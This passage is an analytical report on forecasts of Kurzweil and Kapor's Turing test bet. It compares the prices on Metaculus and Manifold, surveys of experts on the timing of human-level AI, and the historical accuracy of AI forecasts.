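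Temtsin and colleagues' study has a similar problem. The latest version of their paper is from August 2026, but they tested GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, with a prompt that disguised it badly. Their judges were ordinary members of a university, so the near-perfect score shows that ordinary people can identify a badly disguised machine, but not whether they could identify a well-disguised one.

The engineering view is convincing about speed, politeness and admitting to being an AI, because developers already know how to change these. It is less convincing about practised judges. In the study by Russell and colleagues, simple attempts to disguise the text fooled one reader but not the group. Developers could probably do better by training a model against such judges, but they wouldn't know in advance which judges the committee would choose or what those judges would look for.

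Consistency over two hours is the hardest part to predict, because the short tests can't measure the rate of mistakes that would decide the result. An experimenter could estimate that rate fairly cheaply by giving a strong model a good persona, hiring a few editors as judges and running each conversation for the full two hours. Kurzweil has an obvious reason to pay for this before he calls an official session.

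## What do forecasting platforms and markets say about the bet, and why do they disagree?

In the autumn of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, while traders on Manifold gave him 52%. Different wording and the long wait for payment are too weak to explain the gap. Metaculus forecasters also gave only about a 55% chance that a computer would pass a stricter Turing test by the same deadline, so the 85% looks like the outlier.

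### Five years of forecasts

Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* in May 2020, and about 525 people had answered by 2025. Daniel Reeves runs the main Manifold market on the bet, which had 985 traders in June 2026 (*Markets by Daniel Reeves*). Manifold users have also opened at least two near copies of this market. One has the same title as the Metaculus question and was listed as a related market under Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?* in November 2025.

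| Date | Question | Chance that Kurzweil wins | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Manifold, main market | 58% | Not stated |
| July 2025 | Manifold, smaller copy | 60% | 63 |
| August 2025 | Metaculus | 85% | 525 |
| September 2025 | Metaculus | 85% | 524 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | 85% | 525 |
| November 2025 | Manifold, main market | 52% | Not stated |
| November 2025 | Manifold, copy with Metaculus's title | 55% | Not stated |
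| June 2026 | Manifold, main market | 54% | 985 |

Metaculus forecasters had been slightly more confident, at about 88%, when Manifold opened "AGI When?", its market on the year a machine will be able to pass a high-quality Turing test.

The closest readings from the two sites are only weeks apart, so progress in AI between them can't explain the 30-point gap. Different titles can't explain it either, because Manifold traders gave only 55% to a market with the same title as the Metaculus question. If anything, the wording should make the probability higher on Manifold. According to Manifold, the smaller copy there pays out whenever Long Now announces that Kurzweil has won, so a concession by Kapor would count. The Metaculus title, read literally, requires an AI to complete the test.

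The three Manifold prices are close together, but they are not independent. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) describes bots that buy in the cheaper of two nearly identical markets on the site and sell in the more expensive one until the prices roughly agree.

Neither site shows a lasting rise after machines began passing short tests. Jones and Bergen published their 73% result for GPT-4.5 in March 2025. The main Manifold market was at 58% in April and 52% in November. The pair published the full paper, with its 15-minute games, in May 2026, and the market was at 54% in June.

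Individual traders did react. On Manifold's "AGI When?" page, the trader who called the 2025 result strong evidence also bought "yes" shares with 150 units of play money. Another trader, who had tried the game online, was unimpressed by the judges. He argued that judges who pick the machine 73% of the time are playing badly, since tossing a coin would get half the answers right. This is a fair objection to treating the experiment as evidence about the bet, because the bet's committee can choose its judges. Traders may also have expected machines to pass a five-minute test eventually, and if so, the news gave them little reason to change their minds about a two-hour one.

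### A median and a price

Metaculus asks each user for a probability and takes the median, giving recent answers more weight. The median doesn't show how far dissenters are from the middle. If five equally weighted forecasters answer 40%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, the median is 85%, and it stays at 85% if the lowest answer drops to 5%.

On Manifold, the same sceptic could lower the probability by buying "no". The site gives new users 1,000 units of play money, called mana, to buy "yes" or "no" shares in its markets. People who trade well end up with larger balances and can push prices further. This helps the forecast if they also know something about Turing tests, but it can also let a few confident people with a lot of mana outweigh hundreds of others.

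The two sites could therefore show different figures even if their users held the same range of opinions, provided that range was wide. Opinions did vary widely on a related Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* The median among its 791 forecasters was 60%, and the middle half ranged from 40% to 75%. If people with estimates near the low end held most of the mana on Manifold, the price there would be well below the median.

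The Metaculus figure may also be out of date. Between August and October 2025, the number of forecasters went from 525 to 524 and back to 525, and the forecast stayed at 85%. This isn't proof, because people can revise a forecast without changing the count. But few new forecasters were joining, and someone who answered in 2021 and lost interest has no obvious incentive to update their answer. Giving recent forecasts more weight does little to correct for old answers if few people are submitting new ones.

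Manifold's prices also appear inconsistent with each other. In November 2025, traders in a side market gave a 56% chance that the main market would rise above 80% by the end of 2026. If the main market's price of 52% was fair, the prices it might later reach should also average about 52%. A 56% chance of reaching 80% contributes about 45 points to that average (0.56 × 80), so the price would have to average only about 16% in the other 44% of cases. It is hard to see what could make traders so pessimistic by the end of 2026, with three years left to run, so at least one of the two prices was probably wrong.

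Another example is Manifold's market *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech*, based on one of ten predictions for 2025 that Rob Toews published in Forbes. Traders gave it a 76% chance in November, and it resolved "no" on 15 December. One miss at 76% proves little. But the market's creator had promised to follow Toews's own ruling on his prediction, even if everybody else disagreed, so traders were betting partly on one columnist's opinion of what counts as a pass.

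### The same forecasters on a harder test

Metaculus users have also forecast a test that doesn't depend on Long Now or the two bettors. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) collects dates instead of a single probability. "Informed" suggests that the participants know how AI systems behave.

The quartiles of the combined forecast give a rough probability for the end of 2029. The low end of each range in the last column comes from spreading the probability evenly between the median and the upper quartile. The high end comes from assuming that probability accumulates as fast after the median as it did before.

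| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Implied chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 171 | May 2026 | December 2028 | August 2033 | 56–61% |
| September 2025 | 174 | September 2026 | April 2029 | December 2033 | 54–57% |
| October 2025 | 175 | November 2026 | May 2029 | October 2033 | 54–56% |

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a machine about a 55% chance of passing this test before 2030 and an 85% chance of winning the bet. Manifold's figure for the bet is also about 55%.

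Both Metaculus figures can be right if the bet's test is much easier. It seems somewhat easier, because the rules don't require expert judges and a single lucky trial might be enough. But any university could run a long adversarial test, whereas only the committee can run the one that settles the bet, so machines will have fewer chances to win it. A forecaster who accepts both figures must think there is about a 30% chance that a machine will win the bet by the end of 2029 when none has yet passed a harder test anywhere, which seems too high.

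Different groups of people answered the two questions, and the group for the question on the bet was larger by about 350. Some of them may have seen "Turing test" in the title, thought of the fluent chatbots they already used, and given a high number without working through the rules. The smaller group answered a question whose title describes the test as long and hostile. This is a guess, since neither group has to explain its reasoning, but it would explain the 85% better than any difference between the sites.

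Between February and October 2025, the median forecast for the harder test moved to a date five months later, even though GPT-4.5 beat human foils during that time. A forecast that includes some chance of an early pass has to move later if the early months go by without one, so the shift doesn't have to mean that forecasters were disappointed.

### Money tied up until 2030

A trader who buys "yes" on the bet may have to wait until 2030 to be paid, and she could have used the same mana for other bets in the meantime.

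Suppose a trader believes that Kurzweil has an 85% chance of winning, expects to wait four years and wants a return of 5% a year. At that rate, one unit invested today would grow to 1.05⁴, or about 1.2155 units, so one unit paid in four years is worth about 0.82 to her now. A "yes" share has an 85% chance of paying one unit, so she will pay at most 0.85 × 0.82 for it, or about 70%. A "no" share has a 15% chance of paying and is worth 0.15 × 0.82 to her, or about 12%. "No" costs less than that only when "yes" is above about 88%, so she buys neither share when "yes" is between 70% and 88%.

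| What the trader believes | Buys "yes" below | Buys "no" above |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 44% | 62% |
| 70% | 58% | 75% |
| 85% | 70% | 88% |
| 95% | 78% | 96% |

Having to wait for the payout can therefore lower the price of an event that is 85% likely to about 70%, but not to 52%. At 52%, this trader would expect to earn about 13% a year and should buy.

Play-money traders may well want a return of more than 13%, because those who are good at short questions can multiply their balances much faster on those. If so, a trader who believes the probability is 85% might leave "yes" at 52% alone, but she would still have no reason to buy "no" at 48% when she thinks it has a 15% chance of paying. Since someone on Manifold has to take that side, some of the traders must really be doubtful. At a required return of 5%, traders who are content to leave the price at 52% believe the probability is between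 about 42% and 63%.

Loans make the delay matter even less. Manifold has at times lent traders part of the money they have in open markets, so that they can use it elsewhere. If the site lent our trader half the price of each share without interest, she would need a return only on the other half. She would then buy "yes" below about 77% and "no" above about 86%. The actual effect depends on the loan terms, which could change before 2030.

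### Three things have to go right

Kurzweil wins only if three things happen: somebody holds a session or the two men settle the bet between themselves, a suitable machine takes part, and the machine passes. (If Kapor concedes, the machine must instead exist and convince him.) Kurzweil's chance is the product of the three probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The inputs below are invented, and neither site has published such a breakdown.

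| Step | Confident forecaster | Doubtful trader |
|---|---|---|
| A session takes place, or the bettors settle | 97% | 90% |
| A suitable machine takes part | 95% | 85% |
| It passes | 92% | 70% |
| Kurzweil wins | 85% | 54% |

The doubtful trader thinks each step will probably succeed but still ends up near even odds. For example, three steps at 80% each give 0.8³, or 51%. To reach 85%, a forecaster has to be nearly certain of all three, including that someone will organise the event. Forecasters can easily forget a step like that when they enter a single number on a website.

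The confident forecaster's 85% would fall to 70% if she adopted only the trader's doubts about the session and the machine's entry, and to 65% if she adopted only his doubts about whether the machine would pass. With these inputs, the machine's ability matters slightly more than organisation, but either could account for half of the gap between their forecasts.

Prices on Manifold suggest that traders mostly doubted that a capable machine would exist by 2029, and thought that such a machine would very probably win Kurzweil the bet. "AGI When?" is only about when a machine will be *capable* of passing, so it largely leaves out whether anyone will test it. A trader added up its probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, at a time when the market's headline forecast was 2031. The markets on the bet itself stood between 52% and 60% during 2025. These figures may not be comparable, because "AGI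 When?" is about a high-quality test, which may be harder than the bet's.

Traders also didn't expect a model they could already use to be the first to pass the bet's test. In November 2025, in the market on which model would be first, GPT-5, which was already available, was at 4%. Claude 4 was also at 4%, GPT-6 at 7% and GPT-7 at 11%, which left 74% for everything else. Traders may have doubted current models, or they may have expected the only session to take place in 2029, when somebody would enter whatever was newest.

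This line of evidence became much weaker in 2026. The headline year of "AGI When?" was 2032 in December 2025, according to Manifold, 2036 in March and 2046 in May, with about 1,100 traders at both ends of that period. The headline is a mean, so a small chance of a very late date pulls it up, and traders treat the last option, 2049, as "2049 or later". Even so, a mean of 2046 leaves at most about 15% for all the years up to 2029. (With 15% on 2029 and 85% on 2049, the mean is exactly 2046.)

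A month later, the main market still gave Kurzweil 54%. It makes no sense to think that a machine will probably win the bet by 2029 but almost certainly won't be able to pass a good test by then. Perhaps traders had decided that nobody would ever establish that a machine was capable, so this market would default to its last option. Or a few traders with large balances may have moved it. The comments don't show which explanation is right, but models were improving throughout those months, so the shift probably doesn't reflect a decline in their ability. For now, the mean on this market is an unreliable forecast.

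### Forecasts of general AI with a Turing test inside

Newspapers often quote Metaculus for the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI) without mentioning that both of its best-known questions on the subject include a Turing test. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) has four requirements, all of which a single system must meet. One is to reliably pass the kind of test that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal, and another involves the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

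The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median forecast initially moved 24 years earlier over about three and a half years. The median has mostly moved later since then.

| Date of forecast | Median date for "weakly general" AI | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | About 20 |
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | Not stated |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | 747 |
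| August 2025 | April 2027 | 1,674 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | About 1,700 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | About 1,800 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | About 1,800 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast moved 16 months later, while the models kept getting better. The passage of time explains much of this shift. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by January 2026 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by April 2027. By late July 2026, roughly 36% of their probability lay on dates that had passed. Removing that part and leaving the rest of the forecast unchanged puts the new median around the middle of 2029, by straight-line interpolation. The actual median was August 2028, so forecasters had, if anything, become a little more optimistic about the time remaining.

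By October 2026, the Metaculus median had moved to 3 September 2027, almost a year earlier than in July. The lower quartile was 23 September 2026, so more than a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some of that must come from forecasts that users haven't updated, but some users may believe that a machine has already met the requirements and that Metaculus will confirm it retrospectively. If no machine has met them yet, the same distribution implies a median in late 2028.

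The Turing clause makes such disputes likely because it refers to a contest that was last held in 2019 and no longer exists. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4.5 exceeded the 50% threshold for the silver medal. Whether that counts depends on how closely the judges and format must resemble the contest's.

Metaculus users have run into this problem before. In September 2021, one of them posted the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). Five people answered, and their median forecast was July 2031. A month later, the site resolved the question as ambiguous. A forecaster who expected machines to be good enough soon couldn't have been right, because the contest no longer existed to award the medal.

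It isn't clear that the Turing clause is the main obstacle to a "yes" on the general question. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* calls it the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the machine fail. But a trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet 500 mana on "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system, and didn't mention the Turing test. The trader may have been closer to the truth, since laboratories have little reason to make a chatbot learn an old video game.

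Metaculus users have offered little help in deciding between these explanations. In October 2025, Anthony's (2020) *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* listed the "key factors" they had proposed for the question. A joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna had 22 votes, while a serious suggestion about reliable AI agents had one. Some critics also suspect that many people forecast when AI will seem generally intelligent to them, rather than when it will meet the written requirements. If so, the median may change for reasons unrelated to any of the four requirements.

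The second question, on the "first general AI system", has a clause much closer to the bet. Manifold's copy of it, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, requires a machine to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can also send pictures and audio. That is harder than the bet's text-only test, and the machine must meet other requirements as well. A machine able to pass a two-hour text test should therefore be at least as likely to exist by a given date as a system that meets all of these requirements.

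On Metaculus the median for this question was June 2033 in October 2025, October 2032 in July 2026 and November 2030 in October 2026. Interpolating between the quartiles puts the chance of such a system before 2030 at about 32% in October 2025 and 42% a year later. These figures are a minimum for the chance that a machine will be able to pass a two-hour text test. They are compatible with both 54% and 85% for the bet, but they suggest that Manifold's June 2026 price may already be too low given what machines will be able to do, unless traders have since become more doubtful that anybody will hold the test.

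Including a Turing test in the definition of general AI can also make it seem further off than it is. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of forecasts by the forecasting group Samotsvety, called the adversarial test an odd definition to forecast on, because people might still find ways to tell a machine from a human long after machines have transformed the economy. The commenter added that a machine could pass and have little economic effect, for example because regulators restrict it or it costs more than human labour. A forecast about office work would therefore be a better guide to when AI will replace office workers.

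## What have surveys of experts said about the Turing test and human-level AI?

Surveys of AI experts have seldom covered the Turing test itself. At a conference in 2009, a small group gave a machine an even chance of passing by 2040. In a 2022 tournament, the median forecasts were 2046 and 2060 for a system that could pass a two-hour test and meet three other requirements. The largest surveys cover human-level AI instead, a different and usually harder target. The dates experts give can change by decades depending on how the question is worded.

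### Twenty-one people in 2009

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 attendees of a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students. Most of the others worked for research organisations or technology companies, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research.

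The participants gave dates for four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human intelligence. *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reports median dates for the Turing test of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. A straight line between the first two dates gives a chance of about 30% by the bet's deadline.

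It isn't clear which test the participants had in mind. The milestone was to converse well enough to pass as a human, and some participants asked how long the conversation would last. The researchers encouraged those who asked to think of an hour instead of five minutes, because a chatbot might pass the shorter test with tricks. Participants who didn't ask may have pictured five minutes. The 2040 date may therefore combine forecasts of two events that are years apart.

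Nearly all participants agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of the rest. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) quotes participants who thought passing the Turing test would be harder than doing Nobel-quality science. One argued that both require the same kinds of intelligence, but that to pass the test a machine would also have to fake irrationality, imperfection and emotions. Goertzel and his co-authors saw no compelling reason for anyone to spend time and money on that ability.

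People who attend a conference on general AI probably expect it sooner than other researchers do. Goertzel and colleagues describe a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on general AI. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% answered "never". Goertzel and colleagues thought their own results broadly agreed with this poll. That overstates the agreement, since at most 18% of the academics expected success within fifty years. But the academics were asked a harder question, so differences in who was surveyed may explain only part of the gap.

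The philosopher Anders Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), drew a similar lesson from a small survey of his own. He thought it didn't prove anything in particular, because the participants had selected themselves. He also thought that people who answer such surveys seem to have similar pictures of AI.

### Larger surveys, harder targets

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012 and 2013 poll of four groups about "human-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the response rate and the median dates for each group.

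| Group | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on general AI | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association for AI | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI researchers | 29% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| All four combined | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined dates are almost the same as those the 2009 group gave for the Turing test. Doing most human professions is surely harder than holding a conversation, so respondents may have treated both questions as being about when machines will be roughly as clever as humans.

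*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that the largest group, 72 people from the general AI conferences, was predisposed to expect human-level AI early. That group did give earlier dates than the philosophers and the Greek researchers. But the most cited researchers also gave 2040, which weakens the objection, although only 29 of them replied.

AI Impacts has since run a larger series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, under the researcher Katja Grace. It invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences or, since 2023, in one journal. Respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The next table also includes a 2019 survey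 from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), whose respondents forecast when machines would collectively be able to perform almost all economically relevant tasks.

| Year of survey | People who answered | Response rate | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 | Not stated | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 |

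In 2016, researchers thought high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away. By the end of 2024, they thought it was 18 years away. The 2024 figure comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on results that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues put the change between those surveys at 13 years in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, counting from 2060 instead of 2059. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys. But AI Impacts also recruited from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, so some of the shift could reflect the new participants.

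None of these surveys gives a date for the Turing test. AI Impacts' definition requires a machine to do every task better than people, including surgery and plumbing, while the test requires only typed conversation. Read literally, "every task" includes passing for human in a conversation, so a machine should be able to pass the test by the time it meets that definition. The researchers' forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance that a machine will be able to pass by 2042, but doesn't show how much earlier that might happen. Müller and Bostrom's definition doesn't support the same inference, because it covers only most professions.

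### A two-hour Turing test in a 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had done well in earlier forecasting tournaments, worked in teams on questions about catastrophic risks. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast better. Hadshar, writing with the institute, describes the tournament's forecasts on AI.

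One question asked when a single AI system would first meet four requirements:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test;
- answer questions well across diverse fields;
- solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

This closely resembled Metaculus' question on the "first general AI system", with the video game from its easier question added.

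| Group | Forecasters | 5% chance | 50% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |
| AI specialists among them | 9 | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 |

These dates are for meeting all four requirements, so a machine could pass the Turing test itself sooner. The experts gave about a 5% chance that a machine would meet all four by 2029. The superforecasters' estimate didn't reach 5% until 2035.

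Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One team nevertheless argued that if language models kept improving at their recent rate, a machine might meet the Turing requirement within a decade, or by about 2032, three years after Kurzweil's deadline. It also recorded the opposing argument, that researchers had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years and had failed to allow for the obstacles.

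That team also cited Metaculus, AI Impacts' 2022 survey and Kurzweil as reasons to expect AI sooner. Consulting them was sensible, but it means these sources are not independent. If a tournament, a forecasting platform and a famous futurist give similar dates, part of the agreement may come from forecasters reading one another's predictions.

### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts has also asked researchers when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In every survey, the forecast date for occupations was more than half a century later than the date for tasks. It should be no later, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and a machine that can do every task can do every occupation.

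| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three dates for occupations come from the description of a small Manifold market, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, and the latest comes from Portfolio. AI Impacts assigns versions of its questions at random, so a difference in who answered can't easily explain the gap. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and wording contribute. Perhaps respondents think of writing and calculation when they read "every task", but of priests, nurses and kindergarten teachers when they read "every occupation".

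The gap limits how much 2042 can show on its own, since someone could quote 2098 from the same survey to argue that human-level AI is far off. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends avoiding a single median year. It combines tasks and occupations into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year range represents the researchers' answers better than either date alone.

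### Asking for a year or for a probability

A researcher can ask experts for the year in which the chance of human-level AI reaches 50%, or for the chance that it arrives by 2050. Someone with consistent beliefs would give the same forecast either way, but Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that answers in earlier rounds were sensitive to such choices. The group therefore randomly assigns each person one form for the whole survey and combines the results.

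The 2022 tournament may show the same effect. Its question about four requirements asked for years, while another asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters gave 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%, and the experts gave 3%, 45.5% and 85%. By straight-line interpolation, the superforecasters reached 50% in about 2077 and the experts in about 2056, which is 17 and 10 years later than the dates the two groups gave when asked for a year. The difference could be due to the form of the question or to the target, which was Bostrom's verdict instead of a list of four requirements.

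A third definition produced much lower forecasts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters gave 13% and the experts 25%. Those of them who had answered the tournament's question about Bostrom had given higher probabilities for 2050. OpenAI released ChatGPT during this follow-up, which should have raised the forecasts if it had any effect. But the follow-up didn't pay for accuracy and included many people who hadn't answered the earlier question, so the definition may not explain the whole drop.

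Fixed answer options can hide even more. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* describes a poll of Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who include many leading researchers. None of those who replied expected highly advanced AI within ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. The most popular option covered both people who expected such AI in 26 years and people who expected it in 300, so the results may look more sceptical than the respondents were. The 2061 date from AI Impacts' 2016 survey would also have fallen under that option.

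### Who answers, and how old are the answers?

The response rate to AI Impacts' surveys fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024, so non-response could greatly bias the results. Grace argues that low rates are normal for surveys this large. Her group tries to reduce bias by paying participants, sending reminders and keeping the invitation vague.

In 2023 AI Impacts compared the people who answered the survey with those who didn't. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia answered at 84% of the average rate, and those who answered expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than other respondents did. A representative survey would therefore probably give a slightly earlier date.

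A more serious gap is the shortage of people from the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that they are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These employees know more than academics about unreleased models, but they also have a financial interest in believing that their products will soon be very powerful. Including more of them would probably make the forecast earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

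The 2019 survey shows how much the choice of participants can affect a forecast. People contacted for the first time gave 2060 as the date for human-level AI, almost the same as the 2016 result. The researchers also resurveyed some of the 2016 participants, whose date had moved from 2062 to 2076. A survey of only these returning participants would have shown the forecast date moving 14 years later in the space of three years.

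AI Impacts published the 2024 survey 21 months after collecting the answers. In that time, Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4.5 had beaten human foils in short Turing tests. The 50% date had hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then shifted earlier by five years in the 14 months between the two previous surveys. At that later rate, it would have reached the mid-2030s by the time of publication, but the rate has varied too much for this to be a reliable forecast.

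Respondents to a newer poll gave much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews, a technology news site, asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 when artificial general intelligence would arrive. About 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five years, so about two thirds put it no later than about 2031. The poll was small and used a fairly modest definition of AGI, a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The result suggests that researchers have become more optimistic since 2024, but AI Impacts would have to repeat its questions to show by how much.

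### A panel with a median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. In April and May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. It then asked when this would happen, if it happened at all.

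Under the definition, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree by 2100. Assuming that it does, experts gave a 25% chance that it would agree by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

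Newspapers can easily drop the condition and report that experts expect general AI by 2050. Including the 20% chance of no agreement before 2100 lowers the probability by 2050 from 50% to about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The probability reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, assuming that forecast rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065.

That is about 15 years later than the 2042 date in AI Impacts' survey, even though the panel answered 16 months later, after further progress, and AI Impacts set a harder target in almost every respect. Its machines must also do physical tasks and be cheaper than people. The different participants must explain some of the gap. The requirement that most of the panel agree may also contribute, because experts could keep arguing for years after a suitable system appears.

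Questions about what a panel will think are also easy to misreport. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, critics pointed out that the institute had wrongly presented one result as an ordinary probability. The institute had asked what share of panellists would choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030, and the average expert's answer was 23%. An expert who was certain that progress would be slower could still give that answer if she expected 23% of her colleagues to misjudge it. The institute corrected its report.

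### Experts, superforecasters and the public

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for the system with the Turing requirement was 14 years later than the experts'. On the 2026 panel, however, the superforecasters' conditional median for general AI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

The two results involve different people and definitions, so they don't prove that superforecasters changed their minds. Better evidence comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. On a scale on which electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans 10, the average rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. The superforecasters started below the experts and remained slightly below them, at 7.89 against 8.06.

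The panel's organisers also asked all three groups, more narrowly, when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. They used measurements from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete.

| Group | Median date for eight-hour tasks | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
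| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| General public | 2037 | 3 hours |

The best model scored 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that scored 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

The public isn't always the most sceptical group. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and others asked how likely slow, moderate and rapid progress would be by 2030. The 52 AI specialists and 401 members of the public both thought rapid progress somewhat more likely than the 38 superforecasters did. The public may have been guessing at METR's numbers, since most people have little reason to follow a measure of software tasks, but anybody who uses a chatbot can form an opinion about a general scenario.

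Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that closed within a year or so, many of them about politics, and that skill may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months more than AI experts had. Superforecasters were the more cautious group in 2022 but the slightly less cautious one on the 2026 panel, a change that may therefore be a sensible correction.

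## How accurate have forecasts of AI milestones been?

Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI systems would do on written tests, most badly in 2022. They have also overestimated progress in robots, game-playing programs and computer hardware, so the errors roughly cancel when researchers score many kinds of forecast together. Most of the forecasts do only slightly better than a simple baseline. Many of the results depend on the same few language models, so the record contains less evidence than the number of questions suggests.

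### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The oldest forecasts are hard to score because most concern a machine as capable as a person, and people still disagree about whether one exists. Researchers have therefore compared these forecasts with each other. In *How We’re Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions that gave a date. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, had found them by searching online for predictions made between 1950 and 2012.

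The predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely. Even excluding those after 2100, they had a standard deviation of 26 years, and they showed no sign of converging over time. But more than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they made their predictions. The predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed, which is a reason to doubt the remaining ones.

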